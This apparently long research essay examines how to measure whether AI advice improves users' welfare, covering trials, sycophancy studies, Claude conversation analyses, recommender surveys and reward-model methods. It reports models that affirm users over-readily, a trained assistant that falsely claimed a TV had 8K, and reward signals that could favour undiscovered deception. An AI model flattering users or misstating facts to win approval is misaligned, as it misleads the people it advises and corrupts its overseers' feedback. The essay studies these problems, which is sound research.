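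The control group limits what the trial can show about the value of advice. No group went without advice, since everyone talked to GPT-4o and most people in both groups acted on its suggestions. Both kinds of conversation could therefore have helped people without the trial showing a difference between them. A general well-being score could also miss benefits such as booking an overdue medical test or avoiding a bad job, which may not make someone happier three weeks later.

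The results on harm are reassuring but narrow. A second model screened every reply and replaced any that looked harmful. The team later judged that 0.09% of messages had contained potentially harmful advice, and that without the filter this advice would have reached 22 participants. Between 6% and 8% of people in each condition got noticeably worse on short tests for depression or anxiety, with no clear difference between conditions. Participants came from the general public and each had one filtered conversation, so the results are weak evidence about people in crisis who talk to an assistant every night.

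### Trials that found benefits

The same trial found one benefit. At follow-up, people whose model had used their personal information scored 0.05 higher (interval 0.01 to 0.08) than people whose model hadn't, but they still did no better than the hobby group. Personal information may have made the advice more suitable, or it may only have offset the discomfort of dwelling on a problem.

Results look better for chatbots designed as treatment. In a 2025 trial, Heinz and colleagues tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, with 210 adults who had significant symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Those who used Therabot for four weeks improved considerably more than those on a waiting list.

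This is compatible with the British result because the two trials tested different things. Therabot's users had more room to improve and used a specialised product for weeks, while the comparison group was on a waiting list and got nothing. A waiting list is close to the "no advice" in the definition of value, but comparing against one also counts any benefit from attention or the hope of getting better as the chatbot's effect. In the British trial, the comparison group talked about hobbies and so got some of that attention too, which made a benefit from advice much harder to show.

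Earlier studies that Luettgau and colleagues cite often found that talking to an AI temporarily improves people's mood, but it is less clear whether the improvement lasts. *Who's in Charge?* mentions a second randomised trial, by Kirk and colleagues, which studied sustained interaction with AI and also found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being. So there is decent evidence that some chatbots help some people with particular symptoms, but little evidence that general assistants improve the average user's life.

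### How much more often models side with the user

A well-being score is affected by everything that happens to a person, so a change in it is hard to trace to one feature of the advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied one such feature, the tendency to tell users that they acted well, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

The study published in *Science* first compared 11 models with people, and its main finding is that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". That figure is a difference in percentage points, though it sounds like a relative increase. On 3,027 requests for advice, the human answers approved of the user's action 39% of the time, so a relative increase of 49% would put the models at 58%. In the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which has the same title and gives the counts, every model approved at least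 77% of the time, and the average was 87%, which is 48 points above the human rate and more than double it. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* also gives the gap in percentage points, ranging from 38 to 55 depending on the model.

These rates leave out most of the answers, because they count only those that clearly approved or disapproved of what the user had done. Including every answer in the preprint's counts gives a different picture:

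| | People | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly approved | 12% | 25% |
| Clearly disapproved | 19% | 3% |
| Neither | 68% | 72% |

Models approved about twice as often as people did, though two of the 11, Mistral-7B and Qwen, approved about as rarely as people. The difference in criticism was larger, with people offering it about six times as often as models. A user who has behaved badly is more likely to get practical suggestions without judgement from a model than outright praise.

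GPT-5 sided with the user in 91% of its clear verdicts on these requests, the same as GPT-4o, although OpenAI reported significant progress on sycophancy with GPT-5. It did better on a separate set of statements about harmful or irresponsible acts, such as forging a signature, where it approved in 57% of its clear verdicts, compared with 67% for GPT-4o. Developers' own tests may concentrate on false claims or extreme flattery and miss how often a model sides with the user in ordinary situations.

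Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases, compared with 0% for people. The human rate is 0% because the team picked only posts where the top-voted comment had blamed the writer, so any judge who sometimes disagreed with those comments would score higher. Still, 51% is a lot of disagreement, and the models ranged from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen.

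### What agreement does to the user

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts where Reddit had blamed the writer and GPT-4o hadn't, then read a reply that took either GPT-4o's side or Reddit's. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher people scored when the reply or chatbot agreed with them than when it disagreed, mostly on scales from 1 to 7 (trust ran from 0 to 7).

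| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

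Participants who were told they were right became more certain of it and less willing to apologise or change, and they liked the adviser more. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received a critical reply from the adviser apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an agreeing one.

The preference for agreement is modest for any one person. In the third experiment, the confidence interval implies that quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings are roughly normal and we compare one user of the agreeing chatbot with one user of the critical chatbot, the agreeing chatbot would get the higher rating about 59% of the time. But a reward model trained on enough such ratings would reliably score agreement higher.

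Tone mattered less than content. The first experiment also varied whether the reply was warm and informal or neutral and machine-like, which had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. So a developer can't expect to fix sycophancy by making an assistant sound colder, and a friendly assistant isn't necessarily sycophantic.

In the second experiment, AI wrote every reply, but half of the participants thought theirs came from a person. Those who thought the reply came from AI rated it lower and trusted it less, yet they were influenced just as much when it agreed with them. Labelling advice as AI-generated therefore seems to be weak protection against this influence. Participants who thought the adviser was objective were influenced more, and many described the agreeing chatbot as fair or honest.

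### Was the critical chatbot a better adviser?

The largest gap in these experiments is the lack of a balanced adviser. In the third experiment, the team instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", regardless of what the user had done. The results show the difference between the effects of a supportive chatbot and a politely critical one, but not how far either moves people from where good advice would leave them. Cheng and colleagues explain the omission by saying that participants often took neutral replies as approval. They also checked that their agreeing chatbot sided with users about as often as leading commercial models do, so its behavior is realistic in that respect.

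Willingness to make amends also differs from welfare. The third experiment used deliberately ambiguous conflicts, such as leaving a sibling out of a party, and nobody established who was at fault. Some participants probably owed no apology, and the critical chatbot may have talked them into one. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of harm, because independent readers had already judged the person to be in the wrong. But participants had nothing at stake in those conflicts, and the team could not see whether a relationship got better or worse.

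A user's rating of advice about a conflict also leaves out the other person's interests. Apologizing to a sister, for example, can hurt the user's pride a little but help the sister a great deal. If welfare means only the user's welfare, advice that soothes the user but harms the sister might count as good. The agreeing chatbots were significantly less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

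*Science* printed an exchange about the study in July 2026. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Meng (2026) accepts that the experiments establish a causal link but questions their method. According to the extracts in Simanaitis Says' *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), Meng doubts that popular online comments and expert answers reflect how people talk to each other in real life, where they are often sycophantic too. Meng also warns that less agreement could make assistants seem less empathetic and put people off using them.

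In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues concede that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, sometimes all at once. Their original study compared the models with strangers who had no stake in the dispute, and the result held when they used paid crowdworkers instead. They leave open whether friends and relatives would side with the user more or less often.

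How much a sycophantic chatbot changes depends on what it replaces. It may change very little for someone who would otherwise have asked a loyal friend, but it could change a lot for someone who would have asked a stranger for an honest opinion or thought it over alone. Meng's objection applies mainly to the comparison of models with people. The experiments didn't use that comparison, so their results hold whichever baseline is right.

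### Which side the default chatbot is on

In an experiment by Hall and Hart (2026), published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, 438 people each picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it, and the third was a popular model with no special instructions, a condition the conflict experiments lacked.

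Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), reports that people who talked to a validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again than people who talked to a challenging one. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, and wrote longer replies that developed their thinking further. The default chatbot had much the same effects on enjoyment and engagement as the validating one.

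The default condition suggests that the agreeing chatbots in these experiments aren't greatly exaggerated, since people using an ordinary assistant seem to get an experience close to the validating one without asking for it. Lee reports the direction of these differences but not their size, so they could be large or barely noticeable.

It is less clear that the challenging chatbot did people more good. Feeling that you have learned something is another kind of approval, and longer replies might come from deeper thought or irritation at having to defend yourself. As Lee points out, the experiment didn't measure whether anyone made a better decision, and it covered one conversation on one kind of problem. After a few months, people might come to trust a challenging chatbot more or stop using it.

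A different default would be technically easy to try. Lee also describes a simulation at Georgia Tech in which De la Rosa and Madisetti ran 1,280 conversations between eight models and simulated users with delusional beliefs. Telling the models not to reinforce a belief just to please the user reduced replies that affirmed the delusions by 73.8%. The researchers haven't tested this with real people, and a company would still have to accept that users may enjoy the new version less.

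### Ratings of conversations that went wrong

Researchers can't ethically give people advice that might seriously harm them, but some users get such advice anyway, and *Who's in Charge?* looks for it in real conversations with Claude. The paper calls a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Transcripts rarely show what someone values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for each problem. The examples here apply the three categories to the career question.

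| Form of potential | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The conversation could lead the user to false beliefs | The assistant confirms, with no evidence, that the user's colleagues are plotting against them |
| Value judgement distortion | The user hands moral judgements to the assistant | The assistant declares that staying in the job would be cowardly, and the user accepts it |
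| Action distortion | The user hands over actions or decisions that ought to express their values | The assistant writes an angry resignation letter, and the user sends it unchanged |

Under this definition, people are disempowered when they end up misinformed or acting against their own values. Following advice doesn't count by itself, and neither does losing a skill such as navigating by the stars. The definition fits the desire-based and ideal-adviser accounts of welfare better than the hedonist one, because a contented user with false beliefs still counts as disempowered.

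The researchers used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe problem was potential reality distortion, found in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). Moderate or severe potential for any kind of problem appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Reality distortion usually arose when Claude confirmed a false belief at the user's request and the user built on it, and seldom from Claude inventing the belief.

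A small share of transcripts showed that the harm had actually happened. About 0.048% of conversations had signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and 0.018% had signs that a user had acted against their own values. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. The researchers quote phrases such as "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, since most people who regret taking advice don't go back to the same conversation to say so.

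The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems had a higher share of thumbs-up than rated conversations overall. When the harm had visibly happened, the share was well below average if users had acted on the advice or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs, but above average if they had come to believe something false.

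We would expect this split if people can rate only the harms they notice. Someone who regrets sending a message knows that something went wrong, but someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy may think the assistant helped them see the truth. Part of the pattern comes from the method, though, because the researchers identified harmful actions partly by looking for expressions of regret, and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to give high ratings. The high ratings from users who had adopted false beliefs are more informative, because the way the researchers defined that group did not make high ratings likely.

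The comparison isn't an experiment, so other differences could explain some of the high ratings. People who ask for a ready-made message may be pleased because they got one, and sometimes the message will have helped. The researchers found similar patterns across topics, so the subject of the conversation is less likely to explain the result. They couldn't know how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

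The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose during the period, especially from about June 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but the data can't show whether they caused the rise, or whether users became more willing to disclose vulnerable moments or different people started leaving ratings.

### What a standard reward model does with such answers

Companies rarely train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, so *Who's in Charge?* also tests a preference model, which is a reward model trained on comparisons between answers. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, such as ones where the user asks to be told what to do, and the researchers kept the 360 most likely to get one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and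 the preference model picked the best from groups of increasing size.

The share of disempowering answers barely changed when the preference model picked from larger groups. For comparison, the researchers also simulated one selector that always avoided such answers and another that always chose them. The preference model fell between the two, choosing disempowering answers about as often as random picking would.

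This is better than the thumbs data would suggest, since a model trained only on those ratings might have learned to give more answers that make decisions for the user. But a reward that neither favors nor penalizes these answers won't make them less common. If a third of an assistant's answers to such prompts made decisions for the user, roughly a third still would after training on this reward.

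The researchers also found that their automatic grader was noisy. It sometimes gave different labels to answers with the same advice because one added a phrase like "but you know best". They conclude that the true effect may be smaller than they measured. The prompts were also artificial and chosen to be difficult, so the result can't be applied directly to everyday requests.

### Comparing what the studies measured

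| | Measure of approval | Closest measure of welfare | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| British trial | Whether the advice made people feel better | Combined well-being score | After two to three weeks |
| Conflict experiments | Quality, trust, likelihood of reuse | Willingness to make amends | Within the session |
| Three-chatbot experiment | Liking, enjoyment, wish to reuse | Felt learning, length and depth of replies | Within the session |
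| Claude conversations | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Signs of false beliefs or regret | Whenever the user mentioned it |

Only the British trial measured people's later well-being, and in that trial approval and welfare did not diverge. Personal advice did no better than conversations about hobbies on either measure. Adherence was the misleading signal because it was much higher for personal advice, even though well-being was not.

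The conflict experiments give the best evidence that one change to an assistant can both raise approval and do damage, because the team controlled the change and measured both effects in the same people. However, the team measured damage only to judgement and intentions, minutes after the conversation. The Claude study gets closer to real consequences but can't establish what caused them. It does suggest that approval and welfare also conflict in the kind of advice that no experimenter could give.

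These studies find a gap between approval and welfare when people want to hear that they are right. None shows that highly rated advice usually makes people worse off. Many requests for advice don't involve that wish. For example, a user who asks how much notice to give before leaving a job has no reason to prefer a wrong answer. When users approve of wrong answers to such questions, it is probably mainly because they can't tell whether the answers are correct.

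The decisions with the most at stake are the least studied. Lee cites a survey published in October 2026 by South Korea's health ministry and a state research institute, covering 1,019 people who had used generative AI in the previous month. Of these, 449 had used it for mental health or counselling, and 17.8% of that group, about 80 people, said they had made a major decision on its advice, such as leaving a job or a partner. Nobody has yet compared how people who make such decisions on AI advice fare with how similar people fare without it.

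## Asking users later and asking them to reflect

Users usually give a thumbs-up within seconds of an answer, before acting on it and sometimes before thinking about it. Developers can look for a better judgement by asking users a direct question, waiting for later results, showing raters what the advice led to, or predicting what users would conclude after careful thought.

### Surveying a few users and predicting the rest

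In an item-level survey, the platform asks users about a single post or video, for example "Was this video worth your time?" Most users never see the question, so the platform trains a model to predict their answers and adds the prediction to the ranking score. Under X's August weights, the founder's story scored 0.090 and the sober post 0.078. Suppose the predicted chances that the user would call these posts worth their time were 35% and 60%, and X added 0.1 times each chance to the post's score. The totals would be 0.125 and 0.138, which would put the sober post ahead.

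Platforms show these surveys at random, so the answers don't come only from people who felt strongly enough to react. Some people still ignore them, so companies give more weight to answers from groups that respond less, but they can only use differences that appear in their data. If people who feel bad about how long they've been scrolling tend to dismiss the survey, reweighting by age and country won't help much.

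*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that five of the seven platforms at an industry workshop already used such surveys. One platform's predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with the real answers, so they accounted for only about 4% of the variation. Wording also made a large difference. Workshop participants found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and "worth your time" was too low a bar to separate good posts from very good ones. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the question can't serve as an independent check on those measures.

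Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a newer system for short videos. Every day Meta asks randomly chosen viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" It reduces their answers to yes or no and trains a small model to predict them, using the main ranking model's predictions as inputs. The system gives a modest boost to videos with a high predicted match and moves those with a low one down.

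The new model classified 71.5% of videos correctly, compared with 59.5% for Meta's earlier rule of thumb. Of the videos it labelled as matches, 63.2% really were, up from 48.3%, and it found 66.1% of all matches, up from 45.4%. These figures imply that about 39% of the surveyed videos were matches, so always guessing "no match" would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rule. In a test with over 10 million users, the new system increased high survey ratings by 5.4%, reduced low ones by 6.84% and increased total engagement by 5.2%.

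These results show that asking users can improve a feed without reducing use. But a video can match someone's interests without being a good way to spend the evening. The worker who loves a certain singer would truthfully say that another of the singer's songs matched their interests, and might still wish they had finished the report instead.

Another Meta team, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), compared three survey questions in *Retentive Relevance*. They collected about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each question across 18 countries and tested whether the answers helped predict who would return the next day.

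| Survey answer added to the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 78.0% |
| To what extent does this video match your interests? | 78.2% |
| How likely are you to return to view more posts like this? | 83.0% |

Only the last question helped significantly, and the team built it into the ranking. In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.03% and "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6%. This probably made the feed a little better, since people also reported fewer posts. But a company that picks its survey questions by how well they predict return visits will tend to discard "worth your time", the question closest to welfare. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown any longer-term value for users.

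Platforms have also asked users much later about their lives in general. According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes to ranking usually move well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people six months after withholding its "meaningful social interactions" ranking from some of them, and found no difference in general well-being between the two groups. If the groups were equal in size, a survey this large could reliably detect a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations, so the average effect was probably tiny, though a small group could have gained or lost much more.

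### Crediting one answer for a result weeks later

A developer who waits for results has to work out which answer caused them. In the month after asking about their job, our user may ask the assistant a hundred other questions, catch flu and get a new manager. A randomised experiment solves part of this problem because those other events average out between groups. However, the developer still has to wait, and the experiment measures the effect of a version of the assistant rather than of a particular answer. It also needs a lot of people. If well-being has a standard deviation of 2 on a ten-point scale and the new version raises it by 0.02, the earlier rule of thumb requires 16 × 4 / 0.02² = 160,000 users in each group.

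Economists can shorten the wait by using short-term outcomes to estimate long-term effects. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) studied a job-training programme in California whose effects on employment took nine years to observe in full. They showed that employment in the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the long-term effect on average employment, with 35% smaller standard errors. Medical researchers similarly use tumour size as a stand-in for mortality, an example given in a later version of the paper.

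The method uses older data to learn how short-term measures relate to the long-term outcome, then applies that relationship to a new experiment. It depends on the surrogate condition, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) traces to a 1989 paper by Prentice. For advice, it can be written as:

P(Y | S, X, A) = P(Y | S, X)

A is the advice, S is the set of short-term measures, X is what the developer knew about the user beforehand, and Y is the long-term outcome. The condition holds if, once we know S and X, learning which advice the user got would not change our prediction of Y. In other words, the short-term measures must carry the whole effect of the advice. If so, and if the developer assigned the advice at random, the long-term effect is

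E[μ(S, X) | A = resign] − E[μ(S, X) | A = wait], where μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

Suppose the only short-term measure is whether users are satisfied with the advice after a week. In past data, satisfied users scored 7 for well-being two years later and dissatisfied ones scored 5. After a week, 80% of users told to resign are satisfied, compared with 60% of those told to wait.

| Advice | Satisfied after a week | Predicted well-being | Actual well-being |
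|---|---|---|---|
| Resign | 80% | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Wait | 60% | 6.2 | 6.2 |

The predicted outcome is 0.4 higher for resigning, but the actual outcome is 1.4 higher for waiting, because many people who resigned ran out of money in the second year and their first-week satisfaction did not reflect that. Adding measures such as remaining savings and new income after three months would help, since more of the effect would then pass through S. But the developer has to think of the right measures in advance, and advice can affect people's lives in more ways than job training affects employment.

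*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that even with complete measures, the condition also fails if something unobserved affects both the short-term and long-term outcomes. For example, determined people may feel more hopeful after a conversation and also do better later. Hope will then predict success in the old data, so an assistant that only raises everyone's hopes will appear to improve their lives. In the worst case, called the surrogate paradox, a change improves the short-term measure but worsens the long-term outcome.

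Recommenders have had a similar problem. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which Facebook removed some of its quality controls, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had risen above the comparison group's. A two-week experiment would have been misleading in both cases, even though the long-term goal was only more use.

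The method also requires the old relationship between S and Y to hold in the new experiment. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) calls this the comparability assumption and notes that the data it must hold across may vary greatly. For example, advice on leaving a job might relate to later income differently in a recession than when jobs are plentiful. Companies sometimes make a much cruder assumption. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), an account of industry practice, describes the "autosurrogate", which uses the short-run effect on a measure, possibly multiplied by a conversion factor, as the estimate of the long-run effect on the same measure.

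### What return visits reveal

If impulses fade quickly and real benefits last, the timing of return visits might distinguish them. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, develop this idea, borrowing the impulsive and reflective sides of the user from the moreish-video model. In their model, each past session raises the rate at which the user comes back:

visit rate = μ + Σ (α₁β₁e^(−β₁t) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂t))

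Here μ is the user's ordinary visit rate, and the sum runs over past sessions, where t is the number of days since each session ended. The impulsive pull has strength α₁ and decays at rate β₁, while the lasting value has strength α₂ and decays at rate β₂. β₁ is assumed to be larger than β₂.

The table shows how much a moreish session (α₁ = 0.4, α₂ = 0.1) and a useful one (α₁ = 0.1, α₂ = 0.4) each add to the user's visits per day when β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1.

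| Time since the session | Moreish session | Useful session |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| One day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Two days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Each session directly triggers half a visit on average, so only the timing of visits, not their number, can distinguish the two influences. The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, enough data will separate the two, and a recommender can then rank items by lasting value alone. On simulated data, ranking this way achieved the highest possible utility, while ranking for engagement sometimes achieved little more than half of that.

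The method needs a great deal of data. In one of the experiments in *System-2 Recommenders*, a single simulated user generated 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that many sessions. A platform could combine data from people it considers similar, but this might hide the differences between them. The proof also assumes that what users see doesn't depend on when they returned in the past, which is untrue of a feed that updates after each visit.

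A deeper difficulty is that returning can become a habit. When the researchers made impulse and value fade at the same rate, the method could no longer separate them. They also state that they don't model long-term addiction. In the simulation by Livella and colleagues, past rewards gradually build a habit of opening the app, and a user can keep returning after it has stopped doing them good. A method that treats lasting effects as signs of value would count such a habit in the app's favour.

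For an adviser, return visits are an even weaker sign of value. A user who gets a clear answer about their notice period has no reason to ask again, while one who resigned because of bad advice may come back every day for help with their debts.

### Showing raters the consequences

A rater who judges advice immediately has to guess what will come of it, and the assistant can influence that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, try to remove this influence by simulating the consequences first. The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, and each round of training data takes four steps:

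1. A simulated customer asks an assistant about three products, whose features only the assistant can see.
2. The customer buys one of them or nothing.
3. A second model, the world model, works out what happened, such as whether the television had the resolution the customer needed.
4. The customer does the same at another shop, then picks the better service in the light of both outcomes.

The researchers train the assistant on these choices by standard methods. Because the world model predicts the outcome from the purchase, without access to the conversation, an assistant that exaggerates can still change what the customer buys but not how well the product works.

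They tested this on shopping, restaurant recommendations and online courses, with 10,000 training comparisons for each. In the shopping task, utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks the required feature. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. In one case, a customer needed an 8K television. The shop had one at $1,860, one at $1,438, and one at $1,010 with no stated resolution. The assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that the cheapest had 8K, and the customer bought it, for a utility of −1. The assistant trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 set, for a utility of 1.

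Across the simulated shopping tests, training a small Llama 2 model on immediate ratings brought satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but utility fell to −0.71, meaning customers would have done better to buy nothing. Hindsight training gave lower satisfaction (0.41) but higher utility (0.18).

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use assistants based on a newer Llama model. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5, found out whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again.

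| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test based on the first rating would have found almost no difference between the two assistants. This is unusually clean evidence that delaying a rating can help, because the same people gave both ratings and only what they knew had changed. Hindsight training also raised the shopping assistant's average score on a set of tests for made-up facts from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate ratings left it about the same, at 0.43.

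When the researchers replaced their simulator, a 70-billion-parameter world model, with the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model, utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above −0.71. They argue that the world model's mistakes do little harm because they don't depend on what the assistant tells the user, so the assistant gains nothing by distorting its answers.

That argument seems right about distortion, but simulator errors can also do damage by causing training to steer users towards whichever decisions the simulator is too optimistic about. Suppose a new business is worth 10 to its founder if it survives and −8 if it fails, relative to staying in their job. If 30% of such businesses survive, resigning to start one is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 8 = −2.6. A simulator trained on too many success stories might put survival at 60%, which makes resigning worth +2.8. Training would then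 favour honest-sounding advice to resign.

The shopping tasks hardly tested this, because checking whether a television has 8K only requires reading a list of features. Simulating a career requires a forecast that nobody can make reliably. It also has to extend far enough. The paper proves that looking N steps ahead leaves an error of at most

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

where γ is how much the user values each step relative to the one before, and R is the gap between the best and worst possible reward in a step. If each step is a month, γ is 0.9 and R is 1, a year of simulated hindsight leaves a possible error of 2.5 out of a maximum of 10. Three years reduces it to 0.2. Someone who cares more about the distant future, as people choosing a career probably should, would need a longer simulation, and errors in the forecast would have more time to build up.

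### Predicting what people would think after reflection

Another approach is to ask people to think harder, but careful thought takes time. In the two hours one person spends thinking about an answer, 240 people can each give it a thirty-second rating. In 2018, Owain Evans and colleagues therefore proposed collecting many quick judgements and a few slow ones, and training a model to predict the slow ones. They tried this on estimation problems and on political statements that people had to judge true or false.

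For the career question, a developer might collect 10,000 immediate ratings and pay 200 of those users to spend a day looking into their options before rating the answer again. If these users' average rating falls from 4.5 to 3.2 for encouraging answers and rises from 3.6 to 3.9 for cautious ones, the developer can subtract 1.3 from every immediate rating of an encouraging answer and add 0.3 to every one of a cautious answer, so that cautious answers score higher on average.

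The correction may not suit the other 9,800 users, since people willing to spend a day on research are probably more careful than most. It could also fail once the assistant learns to exploit it. For example, the assistant could get the bonus for caution by sounding cautious while recommending resignation. Regularly collecting new slow judgements would limit this but use up much of the saving.

More recent work tries to infer what people want without asking them. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn records of what someone does on a computer into short observations. The model groups observations that conflict or recur and proposes a motive for each group, then groups the motives in the same way to find broader ones. One observation can belong to several groups. For example, juggling administrative tasks might suggest overcommitment when combined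 with volunteering for extra work, but procrastination when combined with a list of unfinished priorities.

If a student uses ChatGPT for homework, a system that models only behaviour would offer to do more of the homework. A system that also models the student's interest in research might instead set aside some time for learning. This is close to what we would want from a good adviser, and it addresses the main weakness of clicks, which is that they don't show the user's reasons.

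The evidence so far is limited. On a scale from −3 to 3, raters gave the inferred motives 1.17 for depth, compared with −0.37 for an existing method. The motives scored lower on accuracy, at 1.30 compared with 1.72, so the deeper interpretations may be wrong somewhat more often. The team also observed 12 people's computer use for at least four days each and proposed actions an AI agent could take for them. Participants judged the actions based on motives to be significantly better at meeting their underlying needs and just as useful immediately.

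These are still ratings, and a person told that they love learning but have too many commitments may agree partly because the description is flattering. It is also unclear whether most people would accept days of screen monitoring in return for better advice. An assistant trained on approval could use a detailed model of someone's motives to work out which bad advice they would welcome.

### Aspirations, and regret that never comes

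Like other survey answers, reflective ones can be aspirational or chosen to sound respectable. Platforms sometimes try to avoid this by asking indirectly. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop reported that users often answered quite differently when asked how angry a post made them and how angry it would make others. The indirect question may be easier to answer honestly, but it measures what users believe about other people.

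Users' settings depend heavily on the default, although they seem better evidence than survey answers because they have consequences. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, only 0.72% of people chose to hide like counts when they had to switch the feature on, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Neither figure can be read as the share of people who, on reflection, would rather not see like counts.

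One reasonable way to test a user's aspiration is to act on it and then ask the user again. If someone asks for more economics lectures, a recommender can provide them for two weeks and then ask whether the user is glad to have watched them. Someone who was bored by most of the lectures has learned something about what they want. But someone who skipped them all may still want to become a person who watches them, and it isn't obvious that the recommender should give up on that aspiration after two weeks. This test is much harder to run on advice about leaving a job, because a user can't try leaving for two weeks and then reverse the decision.

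Waiting also fails when people never discover that the advice was bad. Suppose honest advice gets an average rating of 3.8 after a year. Deceptive advice gets 4.6 from users who still believe it and 1.0 from those who have found out. If a share q of users find out, its average is

4.6 − 3.6q

This is below 3.8 only if q is more than about 22%. If fewer people find out about the deception, delayed ratings still reward it. Training on them would also favour the kinds of deception that users are least likely to uncover. Claude users who had come to believe something false gave their conversations unusually high ratings, and there is no reason to expect all of them to change their minds later.

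Liang and colleagues found a small case of this in their own method. A simulated customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the assistant trained with hindsight recommended one at $950 as the only suitable option, although the shop also had a suitable one at $770. In this version of the training, customers learned only about the product they had bought. This customer's dishwasher had adjustable racks, as promised, so the customer had no reason to complain in hindsight. A rater would have needed to know about the cheaper dishwasher to mark the advice down.

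## Grading advice by expert standards and by results

An expert who knows a shop's stock can mark down an assistant's advice for leaving out a cheaper dishwasher, which a customer who never hears about it can't do. Some developers therefore use experts or a written set of principles to define what a good answer contains. Researchers have also run trials that measure what people do, or how they fare, after getting advice.

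### From a doctor's checklist to a reward

A rubric is a list of criteria for marking an answer, each worth a number of points. For training, someone writes a rubric for each question, a grading model marks every criterion as met or unmet, and the result becomes the answer's reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula:

reward = points for the criteria met / total of all positive points

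Criteria with negative points describe things a good answer avoids, and a result below zero counts as zero.

The best-known medical rubrics come from HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed its 5,000 health conversations with 262 physicians across 60 countries. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points. Suppose a user reports a sudden, very severe headache, which can mean bleeding around the brain. An invented rubric might look like this:

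| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the user to get emergency care now | +10 |
| Asks about a stiff neck and other warning signs | +4 |
| Explains why the sudden start matters | +3 |
| Lists what to tell the doctors | +3 |
| Suggests waiting to see if it passes | −8 |

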